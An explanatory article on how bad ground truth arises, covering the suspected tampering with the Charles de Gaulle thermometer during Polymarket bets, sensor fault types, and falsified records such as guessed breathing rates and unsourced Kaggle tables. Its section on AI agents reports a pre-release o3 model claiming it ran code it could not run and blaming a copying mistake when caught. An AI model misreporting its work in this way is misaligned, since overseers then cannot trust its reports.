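# Faulty instruments and falsified records as sources of bad ground truth

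## Where ground truth comes from and how it goes bad

In machine learning, ground truth means the recorded values that people treat as correct when they train or score a model. A weather model learns from past temperatures, a diagnostic model learns from past diagnoses, and developers test both against more records of the same kind. Those records can be wrong because instruments break, someone tampers with them, clerks copy the wrong line, or people occasionally record observations that nobody made. One small, recent case, still unsolved, involves a thermometer at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport.

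### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

The airport's weather station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. On the evening of 6 April 2026, its temperature reading rose by about 4 °C in twelve minutes, then fell back within minutes. It peaked at 22.5 °C, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), while surrounding stations stayed near 18 °C. The reading spiked again on 15 April. According to station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), it reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then surged from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time.

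Each spike set the day's highest temperature, which people were betting on. Polymarket, a website where users bet on real-world events, reportedly settled its Paris temperature contracts using this sensor alone (Euronews, 2026). On 6 April an account only a few days old collected more than $14,000. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader bet $119 that the high on 15 April would not be 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398. On 19 April Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. According to Ta Nea, it did not announce the change or reverse any payouts, so the earlier bets remain settled on the suspect readings.

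Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system, an offence that carries up to seven years in prison. It told DL News that the complaint rests on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the sensor data. Its spokesman declined to give Insurance Journal further detail. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and handed it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The notice, which announced that ANJ was blocking Polymarket, says only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". KultureGeek's *Polymarket saisit la justice pour contester son blocage en France*, written after Polymarket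 went to court over the block, still calls the manipulation presumed. Neither reports an arrest, a charge or an established cause.

The story that someone pointed a hairdryer at the sensor is unverified. Bettors and weather enthusiasts suggested it on forums, along with a lighter, a laser and boiling water, and it spread because it is funny. Two meteorologists, Ruben Hallali and Paul Marquis, think a heat source near the sensor is the most likely explanation, based on the shape of the temperature curve. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) describes a one-metre fence beside a public road, with no camera on the area, so getting a heat source close to the sensor would have been easy. But nobody has produced a device or a witness.

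Tampering is the best explanation of the public evidence, but it remains unproven. A single spike could be a technical fault, and Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto* lists several innocent possibilities, including a badly closed instrument shelter. The humidity drop counts against a fault in the thermometer alone, because warming air without adding water lowers its relative humidity. Polymarket ran a Paris contract every day, so a spike on any evening would have made someone a lot of money, which slightly weakens the betting evidence. The size and timing of the bets are harder to dismiss. NPR reports that the winning stake on 15 April was about 20 times that trader's usual wager, and Ta Nea reports that it was placed shortly before the reading jumped.

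### From event to label

A label is the ground-truth value attached to one example. In a table of daily highs, the example "Charles de Gaulle airport, 15 April 2026" has the label 21.9 °C, and the whole column of highs is the table's ground truth. A source is whatever produced a group of labels, such as a station, a device, a clinic, a clerk or an annotator (a person who labels examples by hand). The airport station is the source of every value in this column.

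A label like this one comes into being in steps:

1. An event takes place. On 15 April the air at the airport reached some highest temperature, probably the 18.8 °C of late afternoon.
2. An instrument responds. Strictly, the sensor responds to the air in its own shelter, which normally matches the air outside.
3. The instrument gives a reading, a number for one moment. This station gives one every minute.
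4. A person or a program writes the reading into a record. Here the readings go to Météo-France and on into public databases.
5. Somebody processes the record. To get a daily high they keep the largest of 1,440 one-minute readings and drop the rest.
6. The result goes into a dataset as a label.

Bettors have long corrupted weather data at several of these steps. The historian Jamie Pietruska collects cases in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*. In 1871 the *New York Times* reported that speculators on rainfall sometimes stopped up the pipes, which spoils the measurement before anyone records it. In St. Louis and other American cities in the 1920s, gamblers offered government weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify their records of the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. Others in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys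 were carrying them to the newspaper offices.

Processing deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets because it determines how much an early error affects the result. Suppose a sensor reads 5 °C too high for half an hour. The mean of the day's 1,440 readings rises by about 0.1 °C, which hardly anyone would notice or care about, but the maximum can rise by the full 5 °C. On 15 April, the maximum rose by 3.1 °C, from 18.8 to 21.9 °C.

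Processing also removes the evidence. That evening's suspicious climb of 5 °C in twelve minutes appears only in the minute-by-minute data. A high of 21.9 °C is plausible for Paris in April, so someone who downloads a table of daily highs gets a wrong value that looks like all the others. They would have to check the minute readings or another station to find the error.

### Random and systematic error

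Errors in readings come in two broad kinds. Random error varies from reading to reading and averages out to zero: small pockets of warmer and cooler air drift past a sensor, and successive readings scatter around the value the observer wants. Systematic error repeats in a pattern, as with a thermometer that always reads 1 °C high. For reading number *i* one can write

reading*ᵢ* = true value*ᵢ* + *b* + *εᵢ*

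where *b* is the systematic part and *εᵢ* the random part. Take the average of *n* readings whose random errors are independent, each with standard deviation σ. The random part of the average then has a standard deviation of only σ/√*n*. With σ = 0.5 °C and 100 readings that comes to 0.05 °C. The systematic part is still *b*, however many readings go into the average. Collecting more data from the same source therefore helps with the first kind of error and does nothing for the second.

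The rule holds for averages, but many labels, such as a daily high temperature, are not averages. If the air sits at exactly 18 °C for an hour, and sixty readings scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the highest reading will typically be near 18.5 °C. Taking the maximum turns random error into systematic error, so a daily high computed this way tends to be too warm every day, even if nobody did anything wrong.

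Both Paris spikes went up, and both went far enough to change who won a bet. They were rare, so they do not look much like the error of a thermometer that is always 1 °C out, and they did not scatter above and below the true temperature. When errors favor someone's interest, that is a reason to ask what caused them.

### Four causes

The first cause is an instrument that fails. A sensor sticks at one value, or slowly loses its calibration, and no one intends it.

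Unlike a fault, tampering can leave the instrument working perfectly. If somebody did heat the air around the Charles de Gaulle sensor, the thermometer measured that air correctly, and the error came from the heating. A laboratory test the next morning could have found no fault.

The third cause is careless entry, where a person mistypes, misreads or copies from the wrong place. The reporting on this case probably contains an example. Euronews dates the second spike to 19 April, but Insurance Journal, working from station data, dates it to 15 April, as do NPR and Ta Nea. Polymarket switched stations on 19 April, so someone seems to have attached that date to the wrong event. A dataset of sensor anomalies in the news built only from the Euronews article would have the wrong date for the spike, and the error would come from neither a faulty instrument nor a lie.

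The last cause is invented or altered entries. Fabrication means recording observations that were never made, while falsification means altering real observations, or the conditions under which people make them, so that the record misleads. Tampering with an instrument is therefore also falsification, but it helps to distinguish it from false entries because it leaves different traces.

Those traces are why anyone checking a dataset should care about the cause. A faulty instrument, such as a stuck sensor, fails the same way whether or not anyone compares it with its neighbours, so the checker only needs to know what faults look like. Careless slips aren't shaped to avoid checks either, and many produce values that are absurd or contradict another record. But a dishonest recorder may know which checks are coming and choose numbers that pass them.

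The Paris bets show how much harder it could be to detect a falsified record than a heated sensor. The bettor on 15 April needed the day's high to be anything other than 18 °C, so 19 would have won as well as 22. Someone heating a sensor by hand has little control over the reading and cannot also heat the other stations around Paris, so the spike stands out against them. If someone with access to the written record had instead changed an 18 to a 19, probably no one would have noticed, because there would have been no twelve-minute climb in temperature or drop in humidity, and a one-degree difference between neighbouring stations is not unusual.

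The St. Louis case is similar. When the US Weather Bureau learned that gamblers were altering figures on the way to the newspapers, it asked editors to refuse any report with erasures. This stops someone who erases a figure and writes over it, but not someone who copies the report onto a clean sheet with false figures, or an official bribed to record a false number in the first place.

Passing a check is better evidence against some causes of bad data than against others. If a station's readings track those of its neighbours for a year, that is good evidence that the instrument did not fail, but much weaker evidence that nobody made the numbers up, since someone inventing them could have looked at the neighbours' readings first. Known cases of dishonesty are also probably the clumsy ones, so they are a poor guide to how common dishonesty is.

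Checking for dishonesty therefore means asking who gains if a number is wrong, a question that is irrelevant when checking for breakdowns. At Charles de Gaulle, outsiders with an interest in the readings noticed the problem. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, flagged both spikes. Hallali spotted them because he watches the station closely for his firm, which certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when a station records certain conditions. Météo-France runs the station for aircraft and forecasts, and Polymarket's use of it created a motive for tampering unrelated to either purpose. A dataset builder who had judged the station reliable on its past record might have been right until people could bet on its readings.

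### Training labels and evaluation labels

A wrong label does different damage depending on whether it is used for training or evaluation. Training adjusts a model until its outputs come close to the training labels. Developers hold back evaluation labels and use them afterwards to score the model. A Polymarket contract works much like an evaluation, because people make forecasts that are then judged against a recorded value.

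In a temperature model's training data, the wrong label for 15 April 2026 is one odd day among thousands. It matters more in the evaluation data, where forecasts are scored against it. A model that correctly forecast that afternoon's 18.8 °C is marked as 3.1 °C off, which adds about 0.1 °C to its average error over a thirty-day test, while a worse model that happened to guess 22 °C scores better for that day. The developers see only the scores and can't tell from them that the label is wrong.

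The same source often supplies both the training data and the test data. If a thermometer always reads 1 °C high, a model trained on its readings will learn to predict temperatures 1 °C too high, and an evaluation against the same thermometer will score those predictions as correct.

Two related problems have different origins. One is honest disagreement, as when two doctors interpret the same scan differently. Each label may faithfully record a judgement, but the question has no settled answer. The other is data poisoning, in which someone plants false examples to make a model misbehave. Whoever may have warmed the air at Charles de Gaulle wanted a payout, and any harm to a model that later learns from those two evenings is unintended.

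## How instruments fail and what each fault looks like

Most bad readings have duller causes than the suspected heating of the Paris thermometer: a weak battery, a worn part, a calibration that has slipped. The earlier equation for a reading describes many of them once it includes a gain and an offset that can change with time *t*:

reading(*t*) = *g* × true value(*t*) + *b*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

Here *g* is the gain, the amount by which the reading changes when the true value changes by one unit. The systematic part *b*(*t*) is the offset, and the random part *ε*(*t*) is the noise. A perfect instrument has a gain of 1, no offset and no noise. Four common faults each change one of these terms.

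### Faults inside the equation

A constant offset means *b* is fixed at a nonzero value. The plotted series still rises by day and falls by night as usual, but the whole curve sits too high or too low, which can't be seen from the curve alone. Averaging does not reduce the offset.

In drift, *b* grows with time. If it starts at zero and grows at a steady rate *r*, the average error over a period *T* is *rT*/2. A thermometer whose error grows by 0.1 °C a month therefore reads 0.6 °C too high on average over its first year, and averaging over a longer period makes the error larger. On a plot, drift looks like a slow slope that is easy to mistake for a real trend. A drifting sensor can still follow short-term changes quite well. *Sensor Network Data Faults and Their Detection Using Bayesian Methods* (Ni, 2008) plots carbon dioxide readings from three depths in the same soil. The sensor at 16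 cm drifted far from the other two before eventually coming back, but during that time it recorded the same spike as the others.

An instrument with a gain of *g* instead of 1 has an error of (*g* − 1) times the true value. A thermometer with a gain of 1.1 is correct at 0 °C and reads 2 °C high at 20 °C. Its record shows exaggerated peaks and troughs, whereas a gain below 1 would flatten them. Averaging the readings leaves an error of (*g* − 1) times the average true value, so the mean over a winter that averages 0 °C would be correct even though nearly every reading was wrong.

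Raised noise makes the plotted line fuzzy. It is the only one of the four faults that averaging corrects, provided the errors are independent. In one of Ni's examples, a temperature sensor, probably on a weak battery, gives widely scattered readings that still track those of three nearby sensors. Ni recommends keeping such data but trusting each reading less.

### Faults outside the equation

A stuck sensor repeats one value, so the plot goes flat. On a buoy in Lake Fulmor, California, the variance of the chlorophyll readings was about 4,700 in the half day before the sensor stuck and about 1.7 afterwards. Averaging a stuck series returns the stuck value, so if that value is plausible, the only sign of the fault in a table of daily means is that the days are identical.

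Spikes are sudden jumps that last for one reading or a few. Averaging dilutes them, but often less than people expect. Ni describes a humidity sensor that produced a single raw value of 8.5 after its previous 75 readings had averaged 1,817.7, with a standard deviation of 14.9. Including the spike lowers the mean by about 24, which is more than that standard deviation. Whether a jump is a fault depends on what the sensor measures, since light can change in a second and humidity usually doesn't.

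Saturation happens when the true value goes beyond what the instrument can register, so the plot flattens at a ceiling or a floor. Two light sensors in Intel's Berkeley laboratory, for instance, flattened out at exactly 1,847.36 in the middle of each day. A ceiling makes averages too low. Taking more readings or checking neighbouring sensors of the same model doesn't help, because they all stop at the same value. The flat readings still show that the light was at least that strong.

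A clock error attaches a correct reading to the wrong time. Plotted against time, the readings form a curve with the right shape, but it is shifted left or right. If the morning air warms by 2 °C an hour and the clock is an hour fast, each morning temperature is 2 °C too low for its recorded time. In the evening, as the air cools, the recorded temperatures are too high. The daily mean hardly changes, but averaging the 9 a.m. readings over many days does not remove their error.

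Some logging software stores missing values as numbers. In Ni's humidity data, the software wrote −888 for a communication problem and −999 for a fault in the logger. These codes are easy to see in a plot, but a program that averages the column will include them without warning. In a day of 1,440 readings near 20 °C, a single −999 lowers the mean by 0.7 °C. A zero is harder to find because it can be a real temperature. If 5% of the readings from a 20 °C room are missing and stored as zero, the mean falls by 1 °C, no matter how many readings there are.

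The shape of a fault is a poor guide to its cause. A low battery can make a sensor's readings noisy, make them jump or drop suddenly, or leave them stuck at one value, sometimes one after the other. In the Intel laboratory, readings from two temperature sensors jumped when the sensors' batteries fell below roughly the same voltage, then stayed at one value for the rest of the deployment.

### How common the faults are

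*Sensor Network Data Fault Types* (2009), by Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, is the journal counterpart of Ni's thesis chapter on faults. It defines the fault types and supports the definitions with examples from the field. In *Sensor Faults* (2010), Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan report how often three kinds of fault appear in the records of four sensor networks: abrupt jumps in a single reading, noisy stretches, and stretches stuck at an abnormal value.

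| Network | What they examined | Readings with faults |
|---|---|---|
| SensorScope | Temperature at 64 outdoor weather stations over six months | About 0.01%; just over 0.07% at the worst station |
| Great Duck Island | Light, humidity and pressure at 15 sensor nodes over three months | About 1 in 2,000 for light, fewer for the others |
| Intel laboratory, Berkeley | Temperature at 54 sensor nodes | Close to 20% |
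| Lake Fulmor | Chlorophyll at nine buoys over about a day | 35% at the worst buoy; four buoys affected |

The four figures vary so widely that their average would mean little. The two high figures each have a single cause. At Lake Fulmor, the circuit board that converts the sensor's voltage into a number was faulty, and in the Intel laboratory, the batteries all ran out at about the same time. Faults like these affect many sensors at once, which is a problem for any check that assumes most sensors are working at any given moment.

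Other counts are much worse. Ni cites a project that put sensors on a redwood tree and could use only 49% of its data, and another on Great Duck Island that classed between 3% and 60% of each sensor's data as faulty. That range is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1 in 2,000 from the same island. Part of the gap is probably because Sharma and colleagues used only the 15 of 30 nodes that had readings from the whole deployment, and counted only a few kinds of fault.

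The table also leaves out offsets, wrong gains and drift, because a series with one of these faults can look normal and there were no true values to compare it with. The percentages are best read as minimums, because a network with 0.01% visible faults could still have every thermometer reading a degree high.

### What sensor faults do to a model's predictions

A virtual sensor is a model that estimates something hard to measure, such as the temperature of a moving tyre, from sensors that are easier to install. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for how such models perform when a sensor fails. They trained models on nine datasets from six fields, then corrupted one input sensor at a time in the test data. They used ten formulas to generate the faults, most of which were versions of those above, at 20 levels of severity. At the highest level,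 a constant offset equalled three standard deviations of the sensor's normal readings.

Every model did worse in at least one setting than a rule that ignores the sensors and always predicts the training average. Stuck sensors did the most damage, raising the typical error by 92% on average across the models and severities. A soft form of saturation, which compresses extreme readings without cutting them off, raised it by only 7%. The ranking depends partly on how the benchmark defines severity, because a stuck sensor loses all its information even at the lowest level, while a sensor with the mildest offset loses almost none.

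High accuracy on clean data did not make a model robust to faults. ModernTCN, a neural network, had the best overall accuracy before the faults, but its error more than doubled on average with them. The error of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, rose by an average of 28%. Brandt and colleagues also tested a case where a detector has already identified the failed sensor and replaced its readings with their training average. The error of a model they had trained with randomly blanked sensors then rose by only about 3%, far less than when the fault went undetected.

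The faults in this benchmark affect only the inputs. The damage is visible because the labels used for scoring stay correct. When the faulty instrument supplies the labels, the scores can look fine, and it often takes an outside comparison to reveal the problem. People found the errors in the three cases below through such comparisons, and none of those errors behaved like random noise.

### Airport thermometers that read warm

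At many airports the official thermometer sits in a small housing, and a fan draws outside air across it. If the fan slows or stops, the housing heats up and the thermometer measures the warmer air inside, as Mass (2018) explains in *the seattle tacoma airport temperature*. In the equation, this error is an offset that varies with the weather and is large in strong sun and light wind but small at night.

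An instrument can have the same weakness by design, even when it is working as intended. In the 1980s the US National Weather Service began installing an electronic thermometer called the HO-83. *Temperature Data Continuity with the Automated Surface Observing System* (1996), which the Weather Service funded, compared it with newer instruments and traced a warm bias to heating by the sun. The bias was strongest by day and at sunny stations such as Tucson and Las Vegas. A 1993 paper by Kessler and colleagues, quoted in Climate Audit's *The HO-83 Hygro-thermometer* (2007), put the error at Tucson at about 1–2 °C shortly after solar noon and close to zero before sunrise. Technicians who recalibrated the instrument in the early morning would therefore have missed the error.

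The Weather Service created a break in its temperature records when it replaced the HO-83 with automated stations, known as ASOS, during the 1990s. *Comparison of ASOS and HO-83 Temperatures at Lincoln, Nebraska* (Grosshans, 1993) found that ASOS almost always read a few degrees cooler than the HO-83 at the city's airport. The National Research Council's *Automated Surface Observing System Impact on the Climate Record* (2012) also describes ASOS as cooler for both daily highs and daily lows. Tucson used the HO-83 from February 1986 until it switched to ASOS on 1 January 1996, according to Glueck's *Are the All-time Daily, Monthly, and Yearly Record Minimum Temperatures for Tucson*. A model trained on Tucson's afternoon temperatures therefore learns from about ten years of readings that are too warm, followed by a drop caused by the change of instrument rather than the climate.

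The data may now contain another such step. In *Airport Managers and Security Access Controllers Equipped with ASOS* (2025), the National Weather Service announced that all ASOS sites would get new temperature sensors during 2025. The old sensors were more than 20 years old, and the agency said one of the two types, the HO-83/1088, had "reliability issues".

A thermometer that is accurate to within its specified tolerance can still produce false heat records. Between 27 June and 3 August 2017, the thermometer at Lihue Airport in Hawaii recorded highs that broke six daily heat records and tied eight, according to the table in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Defective sensor may be reporting Kauai heat wave*. The Weather Service's lead forecaster, Tom Birchard, found so many records from one station suspicious. A technician found that the sensor was reading slightly high but within its tolerance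 of 2 °F, and decided to replace it anyway. Subtracting 1 °F from each of those highs leaves four new records and two ties, while subtracting 2 °F leaves no new records and four ties.

Mass writes that the thermometer at Seattle–Tacoma airport read warmer than its surroundings day after day, although a Weather Service check against a calibrated standard found no fault. On 15 March 2014 it reported a high of 76 °F, while four nearby sites had highs between 58 and 61 °F. Technicians replaced the sensor and some of the electronics the next day, and much of the everyday warm bias, which might otherwise have gone on for years, disappeared too.

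Mass thinks that most failures make these instruments read warm. The fan explanation makes that plausible, but the evidence is a collection of individual cases, and warm errors attract attention because they break records. Some instruments read too cool. At Albany, New York, technicians replaced a thermometer in 2020, and both the new one and its successor had this fault. A Weather Service meteorologist confirmed in The Altamont Enterprise's *Albany airport needs more accurate thermometer* (2021) that the reading was several degrees off. Subtracting a degree from every airport's readings would therefore be a mistake.

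### The false cooling of the ocean

Argo floats are robots that sink as deep as 2,000 metres, drift with the currents, and measure temperature and pressure as they rise. The pressure gives the depth. In 2006 Lyman, Willis and Johnson used data from Argo and other sources to report that the upper ocean had cooled rapidly since 2003. While updating his maps for a talk the following February, Willis began to see that something was wrong with some of the floats.

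Within months, *Correction to "Recent cooling of the upper ocean"* (Willis, Lyman and colleagues, 2007) reported two systematic errors that appeared to have caused the cooling. One came from a subset of the floats, which had faulty pressure readings, as RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, explained at the time. Just as a clock error assigns a correct reading to the wrong time, this fault assigns a correct temperature to the wrong depth. Water usually gets colder further down, so if a float's recorded depth is too shallow, the water at that depth appears too cold. Where the temperature falls by 1 °C over 50 metres, a depth error of 5 metres produces an error of 0.1 °C, which is large in a study of average ocean temperature because the real changes are very small.

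The second error was a slight warm bias in data from an older instrument, the expendable bathythermograph (XBT), a disposable probe that ships drop into the sea. In a follow-up paper, Willis and colleagues attributed most of the apparent cooling between 2003 and 2005 to the combination of a large cold bias in a small fraction of the floats and a smaller but more common warm bias in the XBTs.

The warm-reading XBTs could help create a cooling trend because Argo floats supplied a growing share of the data from about 2003. Suppose that XBTs always read 0.1 °C too warm and that floats have no error. If the XBT share of the measurements falls from 80% to 20%, the average measured temperature falls by 0.06 °C even though the ocean has not changed. This drift exists only in the combined dataset, so checking each instrument for drift would not reveal it.

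The error estimates in the original paper covered only sampling error, the uncertainty from measuring the ocean at a limited number of places. Both biases were substantially larger than this. An error bar calculated from the scatter and number of readings cannot include a mistake that many readings share, and the error bar shrinks as more readings are added.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how the tissue absorbs red and infrared light. Skin pigment also absorbs some of that light. The more reliable measurement requires a sample of arterial blood, so hospital records contain far more oximeter readings than arterial blood tests.

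*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with blood tests of oxygen saturation taken within minutes of each other. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92–96%, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, under 88%, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients at the first hospital studied. The study grouped patients by recorded race, which is only a rough stand-in for skin colour, but the difference is large and later studies have found the same pattern.

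In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance asking manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Its draft guidance of January 2025 proposed raising the minimum to 150 participants across the range of skin tones. Better testing of new devices would not change the readings already in hospital databases, which people use to train models.

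Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) measured how oximeter errors affect models' predictions in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning under Counterfactual Thinking*. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used oximeter readings or blood tests taken at nearly the same time. Among patients whose oximeter read more than 3 percentage points too high, the models correctly predicted 63% of deaths with blood tests and 59% with oximeter readings. The difference is modest, and the faulty readings were again inputs rather than labels. If a developer used the oximeter to define which patients were short of oxygen, the labels would be wrong more often for Black patients.

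Averaging over all patients makes this kind of error look small. If an instrument reads 2 points too high for a tenth of patients and correctly for the rest, the average is off by only 0.2 points, which a developer might reasonably ignore. But a comparison between the two groups is off by the full 2 points, however many patients it includes. Comparisons between Lihue and another airport, or between the ocean in 2003 and in 2005, have the same problem.

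## How records come to be false

A pulse oximeter that misreads dark skin puts wrong numbers into a chart even when the nurse records its readings honestly. A record can also be false when every instrument works, because the person or program filling it in entered something that did not happen. The motives are mostly ordinary, such as saving a minute, meeting a target or finishing paid work sooner, and they affect which values are false and in which direction.

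### Breathing rates of 18 and 20

Hospital staff measure breathing rate by watching a patient's chest and counting breaths, ideally for a full minute. On a busy ward, it is quicker to glance at a patient who looks comfortable and write down a normal rate. Badawy and colleagues (2017), in *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, looked for signs of this shortcut in the records of 36,966 stays at six hospitals. Breathing rates clustered at 18 and 20 breaths a minute, while heart rates from the same records roughly followed a bell curve.

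Very sick patients should have more varied breathing rates, but the records barely show it. Among 1,318 patients who moved from a ward to intensive care, the standard deviation of the recorded rates was 24% of their mean on the day before the move and 26% on admission.

Badawy and colleagues concluded that staff were often estimating. They inferred this from the numbers without watching anyone take a measurement, so some of the bunching at 18 and 20 could come from honest shortcuts. Someone who counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can only record multiples of four, such as 16, 20 and 24. But that shortcut never gives 18, and counting for 30 seconds and doubling gives every even number without favoring 18 and 20.

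A nurse who records a breathing rate without counting it is fabricating data, even though it saves only a minute and the nurse probably believes the number is about right. It is about right for most patients, and recording 20 for someone who breathes 19 times a minute does no harm. But recording 20 for someone who breathes 28 times a minute hides an early sign of deterioration. The largest errors therefore occur in the records most needed to train a model that predicts deterioration.

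### Pollution readings just under a limit

A nurse who makes up a reading of 20 could just as well have written 18, but someone with a target to meet needs the number to fall on the right side of a threshold. In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported a daily air pollution index, and a day at 100 or below counted as a "blue-sky day". Local officials had an interest in reporting many blue-sky days.

*'Effortless Perfection'* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) tested the reports from 2001 to 2010 for manipulation. Weather and traffic don't depend on the limit, so honest readings should fall just above it about as often as just below. In about half of the cities, suspiciously more of the reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, fell just below the limit than just above it. The suspicious readings tended to come on days when manipulation would be hardest to detect.

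The jump does not show which readings are false or who changed them, and Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive. But some officials have certainly interfered with monitors. In 2017 a court in Xi'an jailed several for stuffing cotton yarn into the air inlets of monitoring stations. This falsifies a reading in the same way as heating the air around a thermometer.

The damage from a small change depends on the label. The limit for a blue-sky day was an index of 100, which corresponded to 150 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre. Changing 153 to 149 alters the concentration by less than 3%, which would hardly affect a model that predicts concentrations, but it wrongly changes the label from "not a blue-sky day" to "blue-sky day". Errors of this kind all run in the same direction and lie close to the limit, where a model has to learn to separate the two classes.

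### Human labels written by a chatbot

Companies and researchers pay online workers to summarise texts, rate them or answer questions. The pay is usually per task, so a worker who pastes the task into a chatbot earns more per hour. The resulting label may be good, but the record that a human made it is false, which matters because people who pay for human labels usually want human judgement.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2025) estimated that around 30% of workers used a language model on a summarising task when the instructions did not mention language models. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder by measures such as disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants recruited through the research site Prolific reported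 having used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions.

Neither figure applies to annotation in general, because chatbots help more with writing a paragraph than with drawing a box around a car. The 30% is also probably out of date, since Veselovsky and colleagues first reported it in 2023 and chatbots have since become better and more common. Trick questions don't offer much protection either. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents.

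Chatbot labels are particularly harmful when a builder relies on several annotators to correct each other. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If all five paste the question into the same chatbot, which is also wrong 10% of the time and gives them all the same answer, the vote is wrong 10% of the time. Their perfect agreement also makes the labels look reliable.

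### Checks that an AI agent never ran

Dataset builders can also hand the checking to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. The agent's report may describe a check that never happened. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a test of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but its answers often described running code anyway. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model gave one along with an account of testing it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model's next reply attributed the error to a copying mistake.

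OpenAI reported a similar test when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and asked its models the questions. The o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. If those answers were used as labels, the labels would be fabricated. Both models are now old and their rates differ widely, so neither rate is a good guess for a newer model.

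An AI agent isn't paid per task, but it may still report a check it couldn't do. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded answers that looked complete, and a description of a finished check looks more complete than an admission that the check was impossible. An agent's work is easier to verify than a nurse's because the software that runs the agent can log every command. If an agent reports comparing 500 labels with their source files, but the log contains no command that opened those files, the report is false.

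### Two tables of patients from an unknown source

A guessed breathing rate at least belongs to a real patient. With some datasets, nobody can establish even that much.

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where users upload datasets and compete to build models on them. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), found plenty of data there that had been used in clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease or its outcome. He began to wonder where the data had come from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model* (BMC Medicine, 2026), Gibson, White and colleagues investigated two widely used tables.

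One table is about stroke and has just over 5,000 rows, supposedly one per person, with columns such as body mass index, marital status and heart disease. The other is about diabetes and has 100,000 rows. According to ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian account of reporting by *Nature*, the Spanish data scientist who posted the stroke table attributed it to a confidential source, and the Indian data engineer who posted the diabetes table declined to name a source, citing privacy rules. Gibson and his colleagues looked for nine items of provenance, the documented history of a dataset, and QUT (2026) reports that they found none for either table. Neither came with information on when, where, why or how the data was collected.

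The contents look odd too. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real clinical tables usually have gaps because patients miss appointments and drop out of studies. The diabetes table has only 18 different blood glucose values for its 100,000 supposed patients, while a meter that reports whole numbers from 70 to 300 could produce 231.

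Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, though all the explanations require processing that nobody documented. Someone may have rounded the glucose values to protect privacy and deleted incomplete rows for convenience. Rounding would also create duplicates, since the records of two real patients of the same age and sex can become identical once their readings are coarse enough. The signs are therefore not fully independent evidence.

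Gibson and colleagues suspected fabrication, but they established only that nobody can verify either table's authenticity. They did not prove that anyone invented the rows, or that either uploader intended to deceive. That distinction matters much less to someone choosing training data than to the uploaders, because a stroke model needs rows that describe real people, and there is no evidence that these do.

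Many researchers used the tables anyway. The study found 125 papers with prediction models built on them. Several named a source for the stroke table, but they contradicted each other. Retraction Watch lists claims that the data came from clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, "prestigious healthcare organizations" and electronic records from McKinsey & Company, a consulting firm. Adrian Barnett, a QUT statistician who worked on the study, said most of these authors were "clearly lying". Whether they lied or guessed, the table can hardly have come from all of those places, so most of the statements must be false, even if the patients are real.

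A few words can make such data look authentic. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* uses what appears to be the same Kaggle stroke table and calls it "a retrospective cohort", a term for a group of real people whose past records researchers have examined. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* is more careful. It discloses that nobody could confirm whether its 1,000 records were real, partly synthetic or fully synthetic, and uses them only to compare methods.

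Routine cleaning can also hide the signs of a problem. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* combines several health datasets from Kaggle, removing duplicates and filling in missing values. Duplicates were one of the main reasons to suspect the two tables that Gibson examined, so removing them can erase evidence that a table was invented. Filling in missing values makes a real table as complete as an invented one, so completeness no longer helps to tell them apart.

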